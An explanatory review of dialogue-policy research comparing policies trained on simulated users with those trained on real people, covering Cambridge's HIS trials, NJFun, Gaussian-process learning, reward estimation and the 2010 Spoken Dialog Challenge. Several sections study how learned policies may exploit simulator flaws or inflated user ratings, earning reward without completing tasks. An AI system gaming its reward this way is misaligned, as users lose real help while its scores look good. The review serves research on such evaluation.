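This is a good result for a policy trained on simulated users whose parameters the researchers had set by hand. The training also included few simulated errors. The policy converged after about 25,000 dialogues without simulated errors, and further training randomly changed only 5% of the important words.

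The training reward was 20 for success minus 1 per turn. In simulation without errors, the policy averaged about 14. With people, its success rate of 90.6% and average of 5.59 turns give a reward of about 12.5, so simulation overestimated the reward by roughly 1.5. The real gap was probably larger, because the researchers stopped counting turns with people once the system had recommended a correct venue.

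Stopping there also hid some later mistakes. In one printed dialogue, the system recommends a suitable hotel, which already counts as success by the trial's definition. The subject then asks for the hotel's phone number. The recogniser gets the request right, but the system replies that the hotel has five stars and is near the park, and the subject has to ask again.

The bigger limitation is that the trial tested no other policy, so a hand-written one might have succeeded in more or fewer of the same tasks. Schatzmann and colleagues said that their policy worked well but was "not necessarily optimal".

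In *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) recruited 36 native speakers of British English to compare four systems, with 108 dialogues per system. They mixed noise into the microphone signal at three levels and also played the noise through the subjects' headphones. Some tasks had no solution, and the system had to tell the subject so.

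Two of the four systems were versions of the Hidden Information State system, one with a hand-written policy and one with a policy trained on about 100,000 simulated dialogues. The researchers had raised the simulated noise in stages, which made the policy more successful at high error rates in simulation. The other two were conventional systems based on a Markov decision process (MDP), again with one hand-written and one trained policy. The researchers had worked hard to optimise the MDP system for earlier trials and regarded it as a strong baseline.

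| System | Found the right venue | Completed the whole task | Average turns | Subjects who thought they had succeeded | Naturalness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, hand-written | 68.5% | 64.8% | 5.9 | 78% | 3.52 |
| MDP, trained | 70.4% | 65.7% | 6.2 | 78% | 3.42 |
| Hidden Information State, hand-written | 74.1% | 63.9% | 8.6 | 71% | 3.05 |
| Hidden Information State, trained | 84.3% | 78.7% | 6.4 | 83% | 3.41 |

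The comparison between the two Hidden Information State systems is the most useful, because only the policy differed. The trained policy completed 85 of 108 tasks and the hand-written one 69, so simulator training produced a policy that also did better with people. The size of the advantage is uncertain. If the dialogues were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 14.8 percentage points is about 2 to 28 points.

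The hand-written Hidden Information State policy may also have been easy to beat. It recommended a venue once its best guess about the subject's goal had enough confirmed details to narrow the search to one to three venues. Otherwise, it mostly kept confirming details. It took at least two more turns than any other system and got the lowest ratings. It also completed no more tasks than the MDP systems, even though it kept track of more possibilities.

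With the MDP system, training made almost no difference. The trained policy completed 71 tasks and the hand-written one 70. This may be because the system keeps only its best guess, which leaves a learned policy less information to use. It is also possible that learning helps only when the hand-written policy is poor.

The results also suggest that subjects' own reports of success can be unreliable. Users of the MDP systems thought they had succeeded 78% of the time, but they had completed only about 65% of the tasks. Users of the trained Hidden Information State system overestimated their success by only about four points. That system therefore leads the MDP systems by about 13 points when the researchers judge success, but by 5 when the subjects do. Gašić and colleagues thought that some subjects were confused about what counted as success. TownInfo's main result relies entirely on subjects'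 judgements, so it could be off by several points in either direction.

The group wanted to plot performance against noise, but estimated that this would take at least ten times as many dialogues. The trial had already taken about 30 working days, including transcription and analysis.

In a later, much larger trial, Crook, Keizer and colleagues (2014) collected 2,193 calls from 85 crowd workers (*Real user evaluation of a POMDP spoken dialogue system*). They compared two versions of the Hidden Information State system, which used either a hand-designed or an automatic method to compress the probabilities into a short summary. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether learned policies are better than hand-written ones.

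### A music player and the meaning of "18 times more reward"

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained a policy on one simulator, tested it on another and then tested it on people. Their system was an in-car music player that had to decide when to stop asking questions and present the songs it had found, and whether to read them out or show them on a screen.

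No such system existed yet, so the researchers collected data by having six hidden people, known as wizards, play the part of the system for 21 subjects in a driving simulator. This produced only 177 examples of wizards presenting results. A quarter of the possible combinations of system act and user reply did not occur in the data.

The two simulators filled these gaps differently. The training simulator grouped similar system acts and pooled the replies to them, so its simulated users could respond to an act in ways that no recorded user had. The test simulator was a bigram model with one added to every count, and it stayed closer to the recordings. Both simulated a user looking for a particular song. As in the 2005 Cambridge experiment, though, both simulators were built from the same recordings.

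The rival policy imitated the average wizard. Rieser and Lemon found no pattern in when the wizards presented their results, so this policy presented them at random, 48% of the time. It used the screen whenever there were four or more songs, with no upper limit, and once displayed 283 in simulation. A designer would have set a limit for a driver, so this was a much weaker baseline than a good hand-written policy.

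Seventeen people then used both policies, for a total of 204 dialogues. They typed their requests while also counting objects in a driving simulation.

| | Imitated wizard | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in simulation | −1,741.3 | 44.06 |
| Average reward with people | −628.2 | 37.62 |
| Average turns in simulation | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Average turns with people | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Average songs on screen in simulation | 61.4 | 11.2 |
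| Average songs on screen with people | 52.2 | 8.7 |

Rieser and Lemon say the learned policy earned 50 times more reward than the policy imitating the wizard in simulation, and almost 18 times more with people. The imitating policy's rewards are negative, so neither number is an ordinary ratio. The 18 seems to be the difference between the two policies' rewards divided by the learned policy's reward: (37.62 + 628.2) / 37.62 = 17.7. The same calculation for the simulation gives about 41, not 50.

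Even a correctly calculated ratio would mean little, because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Adding the same number of points to every dialogue changes the ratio but not which policy is better. With an extra 1,000 points per dialogue, the learned policy would get 2.8 times as much reward with people as the imitated wizard, and with an extra 630 it would get 371 times as much.

The huge negative rewards come mostly from long lists. Rieser and Lemon had fitted a curve to the first subjects' ratings of the screen display. The curve peaks at about 15 songs and then falls more and more steeply. In one simulated dialogue, a list of 142 songs accounted for nearly all of a total reward of −18,701. But a person who hates a long list can only give it the lowest rating, so the curve greatly exaggerates how bad such lists are.

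The subjects' ratings are easier to interpret, and they show a clear improvement, though one much smaller than a factor of 18. On a seven-point scale, subjects gave the learned policy 5.51 for ease of use and the imitated wizard 4.78. The learned policy also did significantly better on the other four questions, including whether they would use the system again.

The learned policy earned slightly less reward with people than in simulation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rieser and Lemon took this as a sign that the policy transferred well. A rough calculation from their standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of −6 to 19 points for the drop, so the data are compatible with no loss or with a loss of almost half the reward.

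The learned policy needed 2.5 fewer turns than the imitated wizard in simulation but only 0.8 fewer with people. Real users often gave the most specific detail first, such as the song title, whereas simulated users mostly answered the question they were asked. A policy that asks too many questions was therefore at less of a disadvantage with people, because they had often told it what it needed at the start.

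The trial also did not test the error model. In training, the system misunderstood 30% of what simulated users said, but participants in the trial typed their input, which removed almost all such errors. The learned policy still asked for confirmations that were now mostly unnecessary.

A related experiment tested a policy for choosing words. A system helping someone connect a router might say "the Ethernet cable" to an expert and "the thick grey cable" to a beginner, but it doesn't know at first which one it is talking to. In *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2010), Janarthanam and Lemon used reinforcement learning to train a policy that adapts its technical terms during the conversation. They compared it with a hand-written policy that also adapted to the user, which is a fairer test than a fixed choice of words. With real users, the learned policy's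 choices suited the user 20.8% more accurately, task completion rose by 15.1%, the time taken fell by 12.6%, and users rated the learned policy significantly higher. It was presumably trained in simulation, since Janarthanam and Lemon also discuss how simulated evaluation differs from evaluation with people.

### Why these trials revealed so little exploitation

None of these studies reports a behaviour that earned reward in simulation but failed with people. One likely reason is that the designers had already ruled out most ways a policy could exploit its simulator.

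While gathering information, Rieser and Lemon's policy could take only four actions: ask about one slot, confirm a slot explicitly, confirm a slot implicitly while asking about another ("Blues for type of music. By which artist?"), or present the results. It therefore could not open with four questions at once, as the 2005 Cambridge policies had learned to do, or confirm a slot without asking anything, as one of them had.

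In the Hidden Information State system, the learned policy was only one step in a longer calculation. Thomson and colleagues write the complete policy as

π(b) = F(π̄(f(b)), b)

Here b is the full set of probabilities, and f reduces it to a few features, such as the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The learned part, π̄, uses these features to choose a summary action. The 2008 version had only ten summary actions, including "ask", "explicitly confirm" and "offer". The hand-written function F then uses all the probabilities to turn the summary action into a complete system act.

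F therefore determines many of the choices that matter to a caller. Suppose the system offers an expensive French restaurant by the river, and the caller asks for something nearer the centre. The learned policy may choose "find an alternative", but hand-written rules ensure that the alternative is still expensive and French. Because of these rules, even a policy trained on very forgiving simulated callers could not learn to ignore their earlier requests.

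The table compares these restrictions with those in the 2005 experiment.

| System | Actions available to the policy | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge flight booking, 2005 | 256 combinations of requests and confirmations | Three rules against pointless requests and confirmations |
| TownInfo | 70 flight-booking actions, translated into tourism | Training kept the policy close to recorded systems; designers wrote the opening and the presentation of results |
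| Hidden Information State, 2008 | 10 summary actions | Hand-written rules turned each one into a full act |
| Music player | 4 for gathering information, 2 for presenting it | Designers wrote the greeting and help; only filled slots could be confirmed |

Restrictions help only if they cover something the simulator gets wrong. The three rules in the 2005 experiment still allowed both strange behaviours. But a designer can use common sense about conversations to rule out a turn with four questions, without predicting exactly how the simulator will fail.

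The tasks also made mistakes less serious. TownInfo had 18 venues and the 2007 version of the Hidden Information State system had about 40, so a system could succeed with a crude search. In the 2008 trial, an instructor sat with each subject and told them which task to do next. A supervised subject will put up with a tedious system for longer than a person who can hang up.

I need not be the case, however, that the restrictions prevented exploitation.

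The evidence for this is circumstantial, because none of these groups trained the same system with and without restrictions and tested both versions on people. The closest comparison is by Henderson and colleagues, whose unrestricted policy scored 34.9, while the one kept close to the recordings scored 140.3. But they trained both policies on recordings and tested them on simulated callers.

Policies may also have exploited their simulators without anyone noticing. With 108 dialogues per system, as in the 2008 trial, a difference in task completion has to reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a learned behavior that made one call in twenty fail would not have been detectable from the completion rates. Researchers could have found such a behavior by reading the dialogues, but most of these papers report only averages and a few examples.

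Outperforming another policy doesn't rule out exploitation of the simulator's flaws either, since a policy can have several faults and still do better than one that shows a driver 283 songs. A stronger test would compare it with a policy trained on people for the same task, but none of these trials included one.

The restrictions probably also limited how much the policies could gain from learning. If designers allow only actions they already consider sensible, a learned policy can do little damage, but it has less room to improve on what they would have written by hand.

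## Policies trained on people compared with policies trained on simulators

In 2011 and again in 2013, the Cambridge group trained a policy on people and compared it with policies trained on a simulator, testing them all on people. In the first trial the policies did not differ significantly, and in the second the policy trained on people did slightly better. Both trials depended on a learning method that needs only hundreds of dialogues. Earlier researchers could train on people only by giving the policy very little to learn, as the designers of NJFun did.

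### NJFun: two sensible actions at a time

During training, NJFun picked at random between the two actions that Singh and colleagues allowed in each choice situation. They counted how often each action led from one state to another in the 311 training calls, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time of day in the subject's task, and −1 otherwise.

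The table of counts is itself a small model of callers. But NJFun had tried nearly all the permitted actions on people, so there was no need to guess how callers would react to an unfamiliar action.

NJFun's learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and usually asked a narrower question if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed a slot when the recogniser's confidence was low, with a different threshold for each slot. In 124 calls from 21 new subjects, it completed 64% of tasks, compared with 52% during training (p = 0.059). A more lenient score, which gave partial credit if NJFun left a slot open but got nothing wrong, rose from 1.72 to 2.18 out of 3 (p = 0.029). The subjects' own ratings did not change significantly.

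The 52% is a weak baseline because it comes from choosing at random. To compare the learned policy with ordinary hand-written ones, Singh and colleagues looked for training calls in which the random choices matched each policy. Twelve calls matched the learned policy, with an average reward of 0.67, so ten succeeded. This comparison favours the learned policy, because the algorithm had chosen it partly based on those same calls. The best hand-written policy always asked open questions and always confirmed. It matched 11 calls, of which seven (64%) succeeded, the same rate as the learned policy achieved in testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning beat this simple rule, although 11 calls are far too few for a firm conclusion.

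NJFun also shows that a policy can do worse than predicted even when it is trained without a simulator. The model built from the training calls predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the learned policy, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks. This was 13 percentage points more than the policy completed with new subjects. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because the algorithm made 42 choices between two actions from a small sample of calls, and some of the chosen actions will have looked better than they were.

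The gains were also uneven. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of the six tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, although the drop was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues suspected that the policy had adapted to experienced users, since most training calls came from people who had already done two tasks. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

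### How hundreds of dialogues became enough

NJFun's method would not work for a POMDP system, which has far too many situations to count. *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers* describes the conventional algorithm, which divides the possible situations into regions and learns about each region separately. This is one reason the algorithm needs around 100,000 dialogues.

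A Gaussian process instead assumes that an action has similar values in similar situations. The designer specifies how similar with a formula called a kernel. The version used in the 2013 trial was

k(c, c′) = p² exp(−‖c − c′‖² / 2σ²)

where c and c′ are the numerical features of two situations, ‖c − c′‖ is the distance between them, p is 4 and σ is 5. Before training, every action has an estimated value of 0 with a standard deviation of 4.

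Suppose the first dialogue succeeds after a single system action, for a reward of 20 − 1 = 19. The method treats rewards as noisy, here with a standard deviation of 5, so the estimate for that action in that situation rises only to 16/(16 + 25) × 19 = 7.4. The estimate for the same action in a situation 5 units away, which the system has never encountered, rises to 4.5. At a distance of 15, it rises only to 0.1. Estimates for other actions don't change.

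The method also measures how uncertain its estimates are. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.1 in the situation the system has visited, but only to 3.7 in the one 5 units away. In the 2011 trial, Gašić and colleagues used this uncertainty to decide what the system should try next. For each action, the system drew a random number from a normal distribution with that action's estimated value as the mean and its standard deviation as the spread, then took the action with the highest number.

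Suppose one action has an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimate of 8 with a standard deviation of 3. The system tries the second action about 26% of the time, because it might turn out to be better. If more experience leaves its estimate at 8 but reduces its standard deviation to 1, the system tries it only 8% of the time. Purely random exploration would keep trying hopeless actions as often as promising ones, which is a serious drawback when the users are people.

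In *Uncertainty management for on-line optimisation*, Daubigney, Gašić and colleagues tested two related rules for choosing actions, both of which add a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated value. With simulated users, these rules needed about 150 dialogues to produce a policy as good as the one an earlier rule produced in 600. The earlier rule sometimes chose the most uncertain action even when its estimated value was low.

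In the 2013 trial, some of the settings for training the policy on people came from work with simulated users. Before the trial, Gašić and colleagues found in simulation that the policy settled too early unless they scaled up the standard deviations during training. They used the same adjustment, a factor of three, with people.

### The 2011 trial: no significant difference

The 2011 trial used the Hidden Information State system, with about 400 venues in Cambridge and 11 summary actions. Over 24 days, 252 crowd workers made 2,960 calls. After each call they pressed 1 if they thought they had completed the task and 0 if not. The policy started by choosing actions at random and learned after every call from a reward of 20 for a reported success, minus the number of turns.

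Early calls went badly. In one, the caller asked whether a pub called The Avery allowed children, and the system replied with its phone number. When the caller later said goodbye, the system said the caller was looking for a French restaurant. Six days later, another caller asked for a pub with a television that allowed children, and the system offered The Avery and gave its address, phone number and postcode in one turn.

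After 680 calls, the reported success rate of the policy trained on people did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained to convergence on the group's simulator. The comparison was slightly unfair to the policy trained on people, because its rate was an average over its last 400 calls, when it was still experimenting, and the word error rate on its calls was 22.9%, compared with 20.9% for the other policy. However, samples of this size could easily miss a difference of up to about five percentage points.

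Gašić and colleagues explained the lack of improvement by suggesting that the simulator, which had taken several person-years to develop, may have matched real users closely. The result suggests that simulator training did little harm to this system's performance. But the system described each situation with only four features, so there may have been little either policy could learn beyond the basics.

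### Users who called failures successes

As the policy continued learning, its performance rose and fell in a slow cycle of around 1,500 dialogues instead of levelling off. An increase in recognition errors later in the trial caused part of the decline. After allowing for these errors, the researchers found the policy more robust in the second half of the trial than in the first, and about as good as the simulator-trained policy.

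The users' ratings and the actual completion rates began to diverge around dialogue 1,500, and recognition errors did not explain the divergence. A task counted as fully complete only if the system had given all the information that the instructions told the user to get.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from people | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
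| Users reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Task fully complete | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Chance that a user called a complete dialogue successful | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance that a user called an incomplete dialogue successful | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The figures for the policy that learned from people cover the whole trial, including the early period when it performed poorly, so they do not measure how well it performed by the end.

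With the simulator-trained policy, users called 68% of incomplete dialogues successful. Gašić and colleagues thought that people easily notice a failure when the system behaves irrationally but tend to assume success when it behaves sensibly. Some of these ratings may also have been reasonable, because a task was incomplete if the subject forgot to ask for the postcode, even though the system had answered every question.

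Ratings like these distort what a policy learns. At the rates for the simulator-trained policy, a complete dialogue earns an average of 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 points before the turn penalty and an incomplete one earns 0.68 × 20 = 13.6, so completing the task adds only 5.2 points instead of 20. With an accurate reward, a question that takes one extra turn increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of completing the task by more than 5 percentage points (1/20). With these ratings, it has to raise the chance by more than 19 points (1/5.2), so the policy can be rewarded for skipping useful questions. The ratings were most informative for the random policy, which performed worst and for which completing a task added 10.8 points.

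Most of the errors in the rewards went in the same direction, so more dialogues would not correct the average reward. Gašić and colleagues pointed out that, in theory, reinforcement learning copes with noisy rewards if it has enough data, because only the average matters, but the average is right only if the errors cancel out.

Two results supported the idea that bad rewards were a serious problem. In simulation, giving the system a wrong reward 30% of the time did much more damage than training it with error rates of up to 50% in what it heard. The researchers also trained one policy on 1,952 of the recorded dialogues and another on the 1,362 of those in which the user's rating agreed with the objective check. The second policy did clearly better, although they tested both on simulated users.

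### The 2013 trial: a small advantage for training on people

In their next trial, Gašić and colleagues let the policy learn from a call only if the rating and the objective check agreed. This left 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls, and performance improved smoothly. They also switched to a different POMDP system, which covered about 150 Cambridge restaurants and described each situation with 129 features, so the policy had much more to learn from.

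They compared the policy trained on people with two policies trained on an agenda-based simulator, whose error model left the user's true act off the system's list of hypotheses 15% of the time. *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation* (Gašić and Young, 2014) reports the same results along with the average number of turns. The users in all three tests were crowd workers, and the ± figures are standard errors.

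| Training | Test dialogues | Reported success | Reward | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5 ± 1.2% | 12.5 ± 0.3 | 6.2 ± 0.2 |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2 ± 1.4% | 11.6 ± 0.4 | 6.6 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 dialogues with people | 410 | 96.8 ± 0.9% | 13.4 ± 0.3 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |

The better simulator-trained policy received 0.9 points less reward per dialogue than the policy trained on people, and the other received 1.8 points less. These differences are direct estimates of the performance lost by training on the simulator instead of people.

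Dividing a difference by its standard error helps in judging whether the difference could be due to chance. This standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the success rates in the first and last rows, it is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5.

| Comparison | Difference in success | In standard errors | Difference in reward | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People vs 10,000 simulated | 3.3 points | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
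| People vs 100,000 simulated | 5.6 points | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 vs 100,000 simulated | 2.3 points | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The advantage in success rate over the better simulator-trained policy only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

The true uncertainty is larger than the standard errors, which treat every call as independent even though crowd workers in these trials could make many calls each. The standard errors also leave out chance differences between training runs. Gašić and Young noted that a lucky choice of actions early on can lead to a very good policy. They usually averaged ten training runs for their simulated experiments, but the results with people appear to come from a single policy of each kind.

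The advantage, if real, may not come from differences between how simulated and real callers behave. The policy trained on people learned from the actual speech recogniser's mistakes, while the others learned from an error model. A better error model might have eliminated the advantage without any change to the simulated callers. The policy trained on people was also trained with the same kind of crowd workers, doing the same kind of task, as in the test.

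The success rates are again users' own reports, and the papers give no completion rates for these tests, so the advantage of the policy trained on people may lie partly in satisfying users rather than completing tasks. The filter does not rule this out, because it discards an incomplete call that the user liked instead of penalising it. At the 2011 rates for the simulator-trained policy, the filter would discard 68% of incomplete calls and 6% of complete ones. The policy would learn from a sample in which 84% of tasks were complete, when the true figure was 64%.

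The policy tested on people earned 12.5 points, while the published graphs show policies of this type earning no more than about 10 in simulation after 10,000 training dialogues, so the simulator did not overestimate performance in this case. The simulation may have been harder than the real calls, and its success measure was stricter because it could check exactly whether the system had met every part of the simulated user's goal.

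### Did longer training on the simulator do harm?

The policy trained on 100,000 simulated dialogues did worse with people than the one trained on 10,000. In 2013, Gašić and colleagues suggested this was "perhaps due to over-fitting on the simulator". Gašić and Young thought the policy might have exploited traits of the simulated user that people don't normally have.

This is weak evidence of simulator exploitation. The fall in success is 1.2 standard errors, and a difference that large would happen by chance about one time in five. The fall in reward is 1.8 standard errors, which would happen about one time in 14. Neither paper reports any difference in how the longer-trained policy behaved, except that it took slightly more turns.

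Gašić and Young also tested an older learning method, the natural actor-critic algorithm, which clearly benefited from longer training on the same simulator. When training increased from 10,000 to 100,000 simulated dialogues, reported success with people rose from 87.3 ± 1.7% to 91.8 ± 1.3%, and the reward rose from 8.9 ± 0.4 to 11.9 ± 0.3. The older method learns more slowly, so after 10,000 dialogues it probably still had basic things to learn. The Gaussian process policy had already learned most of these, and any further gains may have been specific to the simulator.

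In simulation, the fully trained Gaussian process policy finished dialogues in fewer turns than the older method's fully trained policy. With people, the two policies took 6.6 and 6.5 turns respectively. The extra efficiency apparently did not carry over to people, as one would expect if it depended on the simulator. But a small advantage could also disappear in a sample of about 400 calls.

To settle the question, researchers could train several policies with each method, save copies at different stages and test them all on people. At 400 calls per copy, this would soon take thousands of calls. An easier first step would be to compare the transcripts of the two Gaussian process policies and look for behavior that only the longer-trained one showed.

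### Replacing the user's rating

The filter used in 2013 works only if the researchers have set the task, because they must know what the caller wants. It also wastes data, since *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reported that paid users fail to follow their task at least 20% of the time and that a filtered system needed about 850 dialogues to get 500 usable ones. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) added that paid subjects may worry that their answers will affect their pay, and that users often hang up without giving a rating.

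The 2015 solution was a neural network that classified dialogues as successful or unsuccessful. For each turn, it received the user's most likely act, the system's probabilities and action, and the turn number. The researchers trained it on 1,000 or 18,000 simulated dialogues, in which the user's goal was known. Simulated users ask for everything on their list, so the researchers hoped the network would learn to detect whether a system had provided what the user asked for, whatever the original task.

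The researchers then trained six policies with real users, three using the network's output as the reward and three using filtered ratings. In the final test, users reported success in 89.5 ± 1.7% of dialogues with the network-trained policies and 84.9 ± 2.2% with the others. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so the network's rewards were probably at least as good as the filtered ratings. The network also let the researchers train on every dialogue.

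This method still depends on the simulator, whose errors can mislead the policy through the reward instead of the replies. Su and colleagues warned that the training data might not match real users, and found a clear difference in how dialogues fail. Most failed simulated dialogues ran to the limit of 30 turns, while people gave up as soon as they lost patience. A network trained on simulated failures might therefore rely too much on length and miss calls that fail early.

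*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learned from users' ratings to estimate whether a dialogue had succeeded. A Gaussian process estimated the probability of success for each dialogue, allowing for some ratings being wrong. After an initial period, the system used a user's rating only if this probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used its own estimate. It needed about 150 ratings in 850 dialogues. The table shows the success that users reported during training, averaged over three policies for each method.

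| Source of reward | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agreed with the objective check | 85.0 ± 2.1% | – |
| Neural network trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0 ± 1.8% | – |
| All user ratings | 90.7 ± 1.7% | 87.1 ± 1.0% |
| Estimate learned from people | 91.7 ± 1.6% | 90.9 ± 0.9% |

Over the last 350 dialogues, the learned estimate beat raw ratings by 3.8 points, or 2.8 standard errors. Filtering had the lowest score, although it had clearly helped in 2011. The two results are hard to compare because the 2011 check measured objective success with simulated users, while these percentages are based on users' reports. A policy trained to satisfy the objective check may do relatively badly when it is scored on users' opinions.

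Of the 2,096 dialogues in which the system relied on its own learned estimate, users considered 204 to be failures. The estimate identified only 52% of these, so the policy received the full reward for the other 48%.

Allowing for noise in user ratings helps when similar dialogues get inconsistent ratings, because the method can average them, but it cannot correct a mistake that most users make. If two-thirds of users rate a certain kind of incomplete dialogue as successful, an accurate model of their ratings will also classify it as successful.

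## From recruited subjects to real callers

The crowd workers in the 2011 and 2013 trials were looking for restaurants and pubs they didn't intend to visit. A recruited subject usually earns the same fee whether or not the system's answer is right, but a wrong answer may leave someone who calls a public service waiting for a bus that never comes. The caller may also be standing in a noisy street, while a recruited subject usually sits in a quiet room.

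Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, reviewed 15 experiments, including the NJFun and TownInfo trials, to find out how researchers usually ran them. Each experiment had 10 to 72 subjects, mostly students or colleagues. Only two had subjects call from outside the laboratory, and only one recruited likely customers through a market research company. Nearly all used fixed tasks, and most paid subjects for taking part, with no bonus for completing the tasks.

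### Two kinds of caller on the same bus line

Ai and colleagues then ran an experiment of this kind on Let's Go, the automatic bus information line at Carnegie Mellon. Pittsburgh's Port Authority redirects its callers to Let's Go when its operators go off duty in the evening. The researchers compared 200 of these calls, from two weekdays and two weekend days, with 102 calls by 39 subjects recruited at the University of Pittsburgh. The subjects used a landline in the laboratory, practised for two minutes and then asked about three journeys. They saw the journeys as maps so that the instructions wouldn't influence their wording.

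Let's Go collected enough information to search for a bus, and reported a result, in 80.7% of the recruited subjects' calls but only 67% of the real callers' calls. Calls counted whether or not the result was right. One of the subjects' three assigned journeys required a change of bus, which Let's Go couldn't handle, so the gap might have been wider with easier tasks.

The researchers listened to the beginnings of the calls and found that 20% of the real callers' utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the subjects'. Real callers also interrupted the system more, used the telephone keypad more and asked for help more often. Subjects said more in each turn and stayed on the line for more turns, which suggested to the researchers that they were more patient and tried harder.

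The two groups also asked for different things. Most real callers answered the opening question with a route number, and many already knew which bus they wanted and needed only the time. Subjects often began by naming a stop, probably because their tasks were about getting from one place to another. A simulator that draws its callers' goals at random from a database can likewise give them needs that few real callers have.

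Ai and colleagues nevertheless thought that a simulator of dialogue acts might be much the same whether it learned from subjects or from real callers, because the two groups' calls had a similar structure. The evidence for this is thin. They sorted user acts into three kinds, and two differed significantly in frequency. Subjects gave more yes-or-no answers than real callers and fewer replies that the system couldn't interpret. A simulator must also model how callers reply to each question, and two groups can provide information equally often overall but respond differently to the same question.

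### The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010

Three years later, several research groups put their own systems on the Pittsburgh line. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes the rules and results. A caller had to give a departure stop, an arrival stop and a time, and could add a route number. Let's Go had received more than 130,000 such calls since March 2005. Carnegie Mellon gave the entrants its software and several years of recorded calls.

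The organisers called the four systems SYS1 to SYS4 without saying who had built them, but the call counts in the teams' own papers identify three of them. SYS1 was the existing Carnegie Mellon service, SYS3 came from Cambridge and SYS4 from AT&T. SYS2 was one graduate student's class project, and the organisers kept it out of the public test because of connection problems and a low completion rate.

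In the control test, researchers from the participating groups called each system twice, using scenarios from a web page. Most of them knew a lot about dialogue systems but little about Pittsburgh. The live test took place in July and August 2010. The organisers switched between the three remaining systems about every two days, until each had answered the public's calls for 14 days with the same mix of weekdays and weekends.

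People then checked every call by hand. A call succeeded if the system gave the right timetable, or correctly said that no bus served the route or ran at that time. The checkers also accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk, a time within an hour of the one requested, and a different bus that made the same journey. They left out live calls in which the caller said nothing. A call that ended without an answer counted as a failure, even if the caller had hung up because the bus had arrived.

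| | SYS1 (Carnegie Mellon) | SYS3 (Cambridge) | SYS4 (AT&T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, researchers | 64.9 ± 5.0% | 89.4 ± 3.6% | 74.6 ± 4.8% |
| Completion, real callers | 60.3 ± 1.9% | 64.6 ± 2.3% | 71.9 ± 1.7% |
| Word error rate, researchers | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Word error rate, real callers | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Average call, researchers | 155 seconds | 96 seconds | 154 seconds |
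| Average call, real callers | 111 seconds | 80 seconds | 126 seconds |

The Cambridge system was clearly the best with researchers, but AT&T's was the best with the public. Cambridge's completion rate was 24.8 percentage points lower with the public than with researchers, a drop of almost six standard errors. The other two systems' rates fell by less than one standard error, so those drops may be due to chance. After the control test, Thomson and colleagues reported that their system beat the existing service by 24.5 points. With real callers its lead was 4.3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

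The kinds of failure changed too. The next table, calculated from the published breakdown of outcomes, shows each kind as a percentage of all calls.

| | No answer | Wrongly said there was no bus | Wrong timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1, researchers | 3.3% | 5.5% | 26.3% |
| SYS1, real callers | 18.5% | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| SYS3, researchers | 1.3% | 0% | 9.3% |
| SYS3, real callers | 14.0% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
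| SYS4, researchers | 9.6% | 0% | 15.7% |
| SYS4, real callers | 11.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% |

When researchers called, all three systems failed mostly by reading out the wrong timetable. Real callers got fewer wrong timetables, perhaps because someone who lives in Pittsburgh notices a wrong stop and corrects it or hangs up, while a researcher in another country may not. But many more of their calls ended with no answer or with a false statement that no bus was available. The Cambridge system made that false statement in 18% of real calls and in none of the researchers' calls. Recognition errors probably caused many of these failures, because a misheard stop can easily produce a journey that no bus makes.

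### Word errors and open questions

Recognition errors also fit the overall pattern. Among the four of the six results with the highest word error rates, completion falls steadily as errors rise, from 71.9% at an error rate of 35.7% to 60.3% at 43.8%. Black and colleagues found that success declined similarly with word errors for all three systems, and concluded that errors explained much of the variation in the live test. The Cambridge system's error rate rose by 14.6 points when the public began using it, compared with 8.2 for AT&T's and 5.4 for Carnegie Mellon's.

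The way the systems asked questions may be part of the reason. AT&T's system asked for one piece of information at a time, and its recogniser accepted only answers to that question and a few commands such as "start over". The Cambridge system let callers say anything at any point, so its recogniser had to consider its whole 1,700-word vocabulary every time. Black and colleagues suggested that the researchers in the control test may have spoken much the same way whatever the prompt, while the public needed more guidance. If so, the open style did little harm in the control test but much more once the public was calling.

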